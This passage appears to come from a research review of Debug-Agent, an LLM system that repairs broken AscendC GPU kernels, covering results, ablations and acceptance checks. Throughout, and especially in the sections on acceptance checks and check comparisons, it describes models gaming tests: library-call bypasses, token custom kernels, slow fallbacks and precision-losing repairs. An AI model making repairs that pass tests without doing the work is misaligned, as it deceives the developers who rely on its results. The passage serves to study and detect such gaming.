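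A conventional program, called the engine, controls the repair loop. It compiles and profiles the broken kernel, then searches a knowledge base for bugs of the same type in similar operations. The model uses this evidence to diagnose the fault and edit the code. If the first attempt fails, the model can have the engine add probes that report statistics on intermediate values, which can show where the calculation goes wrong.

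The engine saves the best-scoring kernel and restores it after two consecutive attempts fail to improve on it. Each new prompt lists earlier fixes and their results, and forbids approaches that have stalled or made things worse. Each task gets at most five rounds of repair.

The model can run its own diagnostic tests, but only the engine can accept a repair. The engine first runs a small set of tests to keep each round fast. If the kernel passes, the engine runs a larger set covering more input shapes and number formats. It also scans the code for signs that the kernel relies on a library for the computation.

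In a separate demonstration, a kernel kept running totals in 32-bit precision, while the reference rounded to 16 bits at every step. A three-line change made the kernel round the same way, and it passed. This was a proper repair because the task was to match the reference. It would have been degenerate if the user had wanted the most accurate total, since it made the arithmetic less precise.

### Results on the 27 kernels

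The main experiment used the model Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. Debug-Agent ran once per kernel, and each run could include several rounds of repair. The researchers compared Debug-Agent with CANNBot's own repair workflow and with CANNBot rewriting each kernel from scratch.

| Method | Successful kernels out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Debug-Agent | 18 |
| CANNBot's repair workflow | 12 |
| Three fresh regenerations, counting any success | 11 |
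| One fresh regeneration | 5 to 8 |

Debug-Agent did significantly better than each single regeneration, but its lead over all three together could be due to chance (p = 0.12). It solved 11 kernels that all three regenerations missed, while the regenerations together solved 4 that Debug-Agent missed. If cached text is counted, the three regenerations used about 14 times as many tokens per successful kernel as Debug-Agent.

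The comparison with CANNBot's repair workflow is fairer, because both methods started from the same broken kernels and had the same model, budget and final tests. The gap of six kernels could be due to chance (p = 0.109). With another model, Kimi K3, Debug-Agent repaired 21 kernels and CANNBot 16 (p = 0.18). Debug-Agent again repaired more, but the test used the same 27 kernels, so it is weak evidence of how the method would do on others.

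Success also depended on how much the final tests covered. Debug-Agent repaired all four kernels in the most advanced group, which had 5 to 10 final test cases each. It repaired three of the nine in a nominally easier group, where several kernels had 10 cases during repair and about 50 in the final evaluation. Three of the failed repairs in that group gave correct results on 98% of the final cases.

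### Which parts of the procedure helped?

The researchers removed parts of Debug-Agent and ran it again on the same kernels.

| Version | Successful kernels | p, compared with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 18 | |
| No knowledge base | 13 | 0.23 |
| No diagnostic evidence | 15 | 0.38 |
| No adaptive stopping rules | 18 | 1.00 |

The researchers conclude that the knowledge base drives recovery. It may well help, since models have been trained on little AscendC code, but a drop of five repaired kernels in a single run is weak evidence. The version without diagnostic evidence also couldn't search the knowledge base, because the search depended on that evidence. Yet it repaired two more kernels than the version that lost only the knowledge base. Unless the diagnostic evidence was harmful, chance must explain at least part of these differences.

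The ablation that removes the extra diagnostic evidence comes closest to testing a diagnose-first procedure. But the model could still diagnose the bug before editing, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model skips diagnosis. The adaptive stopping rules, which end runs that seem to have stalled, didn't change the number of successes, and the system used fewer tokens without them.

The ablations didn't remove rollback or the engine's control of acceptance, so the effect of each is unknown. Giving the engine the final decision does at least prevent a model from getting a failed repair accepted by calling it a success.

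### What the acceptance checks caught

With the bypass check off, the system accepted 16 repairs, 2 of which were invalid. One used PyTorch's library on the CPU to pad and prepare the data for a 3D convolution. The other used the library to compute an output shape that depended on the data. Both were partial bypasses, because the library did only part of the calculation.

In the main run, which had the check on, Debug-Agent produced valid repairs for both kernels. The check may have helped the model find them, but with one run per kernel this could also be luck.

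The researchers used the main runs to estimate the value of the larger test set, without running the system again. They found the point at which each kernel first passed the small test set. Stopping there would have produced 18 apparent successes, but the larger set did not confirm 6 of them. Three gave wrong results. For the other three, the larger evaluation crashed, so it was unclear whether the kernel was correct at that point.

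Four of the six kernels later became valid repairs in the same runs, including two of the three that had given wrong results. Sending a kernel back after it fails a wider test can therefore lead to a real repair. This rarely happened when Qi and colleagues strengthened the tests for GenProg.

The third kernel that had given wrong results later passed every numerical test, but the researchers excluded it because it violated the integrity rules. It is unclear when the violation first appeared.

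### A slow kernel can still count as a success

Without a speed threshold, Debug-Agent would have no way to reject a slow but genuine custom kernel. Rollback wouldn't help, because the engine appears to rank versions by how many test cases they pass.

*Don't Regenerate, Debug* lists slower fallbacks among the ways an agent can satisfy tests dishonestly, and cites CUDABeaver on the problem. But it doesn't report running times for the 18 successful repairs, so any of them may have made the code slower.

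These kernels would suit a test of degenerate repair. Unlike many of CUDABeaver's programs, all 27 compiled and ran before the repair, so researchers could time each one before and after. A broken kernel's running time can be a misleading baseline if the bug makes the kernel skip work, but a kernel with swapped indices or incorrect rounding usually still does most of its work.

### Which checks would reject each repair?

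The table shows which of the invented repairs from the opening example each type of check can detect. Repair A corrects the index (0.8 ms), Repair B removes the tiling (6 ms) and Repair C calls the library (1.0 ms). The last column is for Repair C with a token custom kernel added. The kernel's assumed runtime before the bug appeared is 0.8 ms.

| Check | A | B | C | C with token kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
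| Wider output tests | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| At least 0.7 times the reference's speed | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| At most 3% slower than before the bug | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Source scan for library calls | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| A custom kernel must run | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| A custom kernel must do the main calculation | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
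| Deletion check on files | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

All of these repairs pass the wider output tests, but those tests are still necessary because even Repair A might work only for the input shapes in the original tests.

A check that compares the repair's speed with the original kernel's rejects Repair C here only because the library is slower. Libraries are often faster than custom code, and a call to a faster one would pass, so the check can't reliably show whether a repair uses custom code or a library for the computation.

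A source scan is easy to get around, but it takes so little compute that it can run after every attempt. An execution-path check traces the calls from the function being tested to the kernel that does the calculation. This takes more work, but it can detect a custom kernel that never runs or only copies a finished result.

Tracing a single run can still miss a fallback that the program uses only for other inputs. For example, an error handler might call PyTorch only when the custom kernel fails on an unusually large matrix. Also searching the source code and testing a wider range of inputs makes such a fallback harder to miss.

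The deletion check accepts Repair B because the file is still there, even though the tiling is gone. It works better against feature deletion, the problem it was built for, and removed most such deletions in Wynter's experiment. For a custom GPU kernel, the most useful combination is a speed gate to reject Repair B and an execution-path check to reject Repair C. In CUDABeaver, a speed gate cut GPT-5.4's success rate by almost half.

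### False alarms

Checks can also reject good repairs. Debug-Agent's automatic bypass check flagged 12 kernels as cheating, although they had passed the full numerical tests and the researchers later cleared them. Eleven came from fresh regenerations and one from Debug-Agent. The two methods produced 39 valid results in total, so the check wrongly flagged almost a third of them.

One cause was that the scanner was built for a single program layout, so it could miss a custom kernel that the program launched from a different type of file. It also had trouble telling a library call that does the calculation from one that only reads an array's shape or reserves memory. The researchers resolved the doubtful cases by tracing the code from the Python model to the custom kernel.

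If the researchers had relied on the automatic result, these false alarms would have made Debug-Agent's lead over three regenerations 33.3 percentage points instead of the 25.9 found after the review. Debug-Agent probably had fewer false alarms because it had worked with the scanner's verdicts during repair, while CANNBot had regenerated kernels without them. Because the review reduced their own system's lead, the researchers are less likely to have cleared kernels to improve their result.

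A false alarm inside a repair loop can do more harm than one in a final report because it can lead the model to change code that already works, and the next version may be worse. Saving flagged versions for review would reduce this risk, although a person can't review every attempt in a long automated run.

Numerical tests also raise false alarms because correct kernels can add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different answers from rounding. When KernelOPT finds such a difference in a complete model, it recalculates the answer in 64-bit precision. It can then accept a candidate whose largest error is up to ten times that of the original program, or sometimes more if the error itself is small.

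This avoids rejecting harmless differences, but it also lets a program trade precision for speed. Sixteen of Poddar and colleagues' programs used reduced-precision matrix multiplications, and one more left the precision setting to Triton's default. When they counted all 17 as no faster than the baseline, the average speedup on single-operation tasks fell from 1.40 to 1.14. Reduced precision explains only part of that drop, because many of the programs had other optimisations too. Still, a team that adds a speed gate should also state how much precision a repair has to keep, or the gate may encourage degenerate repairs that gain speed by losing precision.

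### Using these checks in ordinary software

Some of these methods also work outside GPU code with little change. A repair system for a web service can save the last good version, run a larger test set before accepting a change, and make that decision outside the model. It can also report deleted files and request a reason, so that justified deletions don't fail automatically.

Checking speed takes more preparation. A developer could time a few important operations before and after the repair, using the same machine and inputs. For a cache, the test should repeat the same request, because a single request may take just as long without the cache.

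A developer could also check the execution path by disabling functions and rerunning the tests, as Ma and colleagues did. This could show whether a repaired program still uses the project's own compression code or has switched to another library. As with a GPU kernel, the developer first has to decide whether switching would be acceptable.
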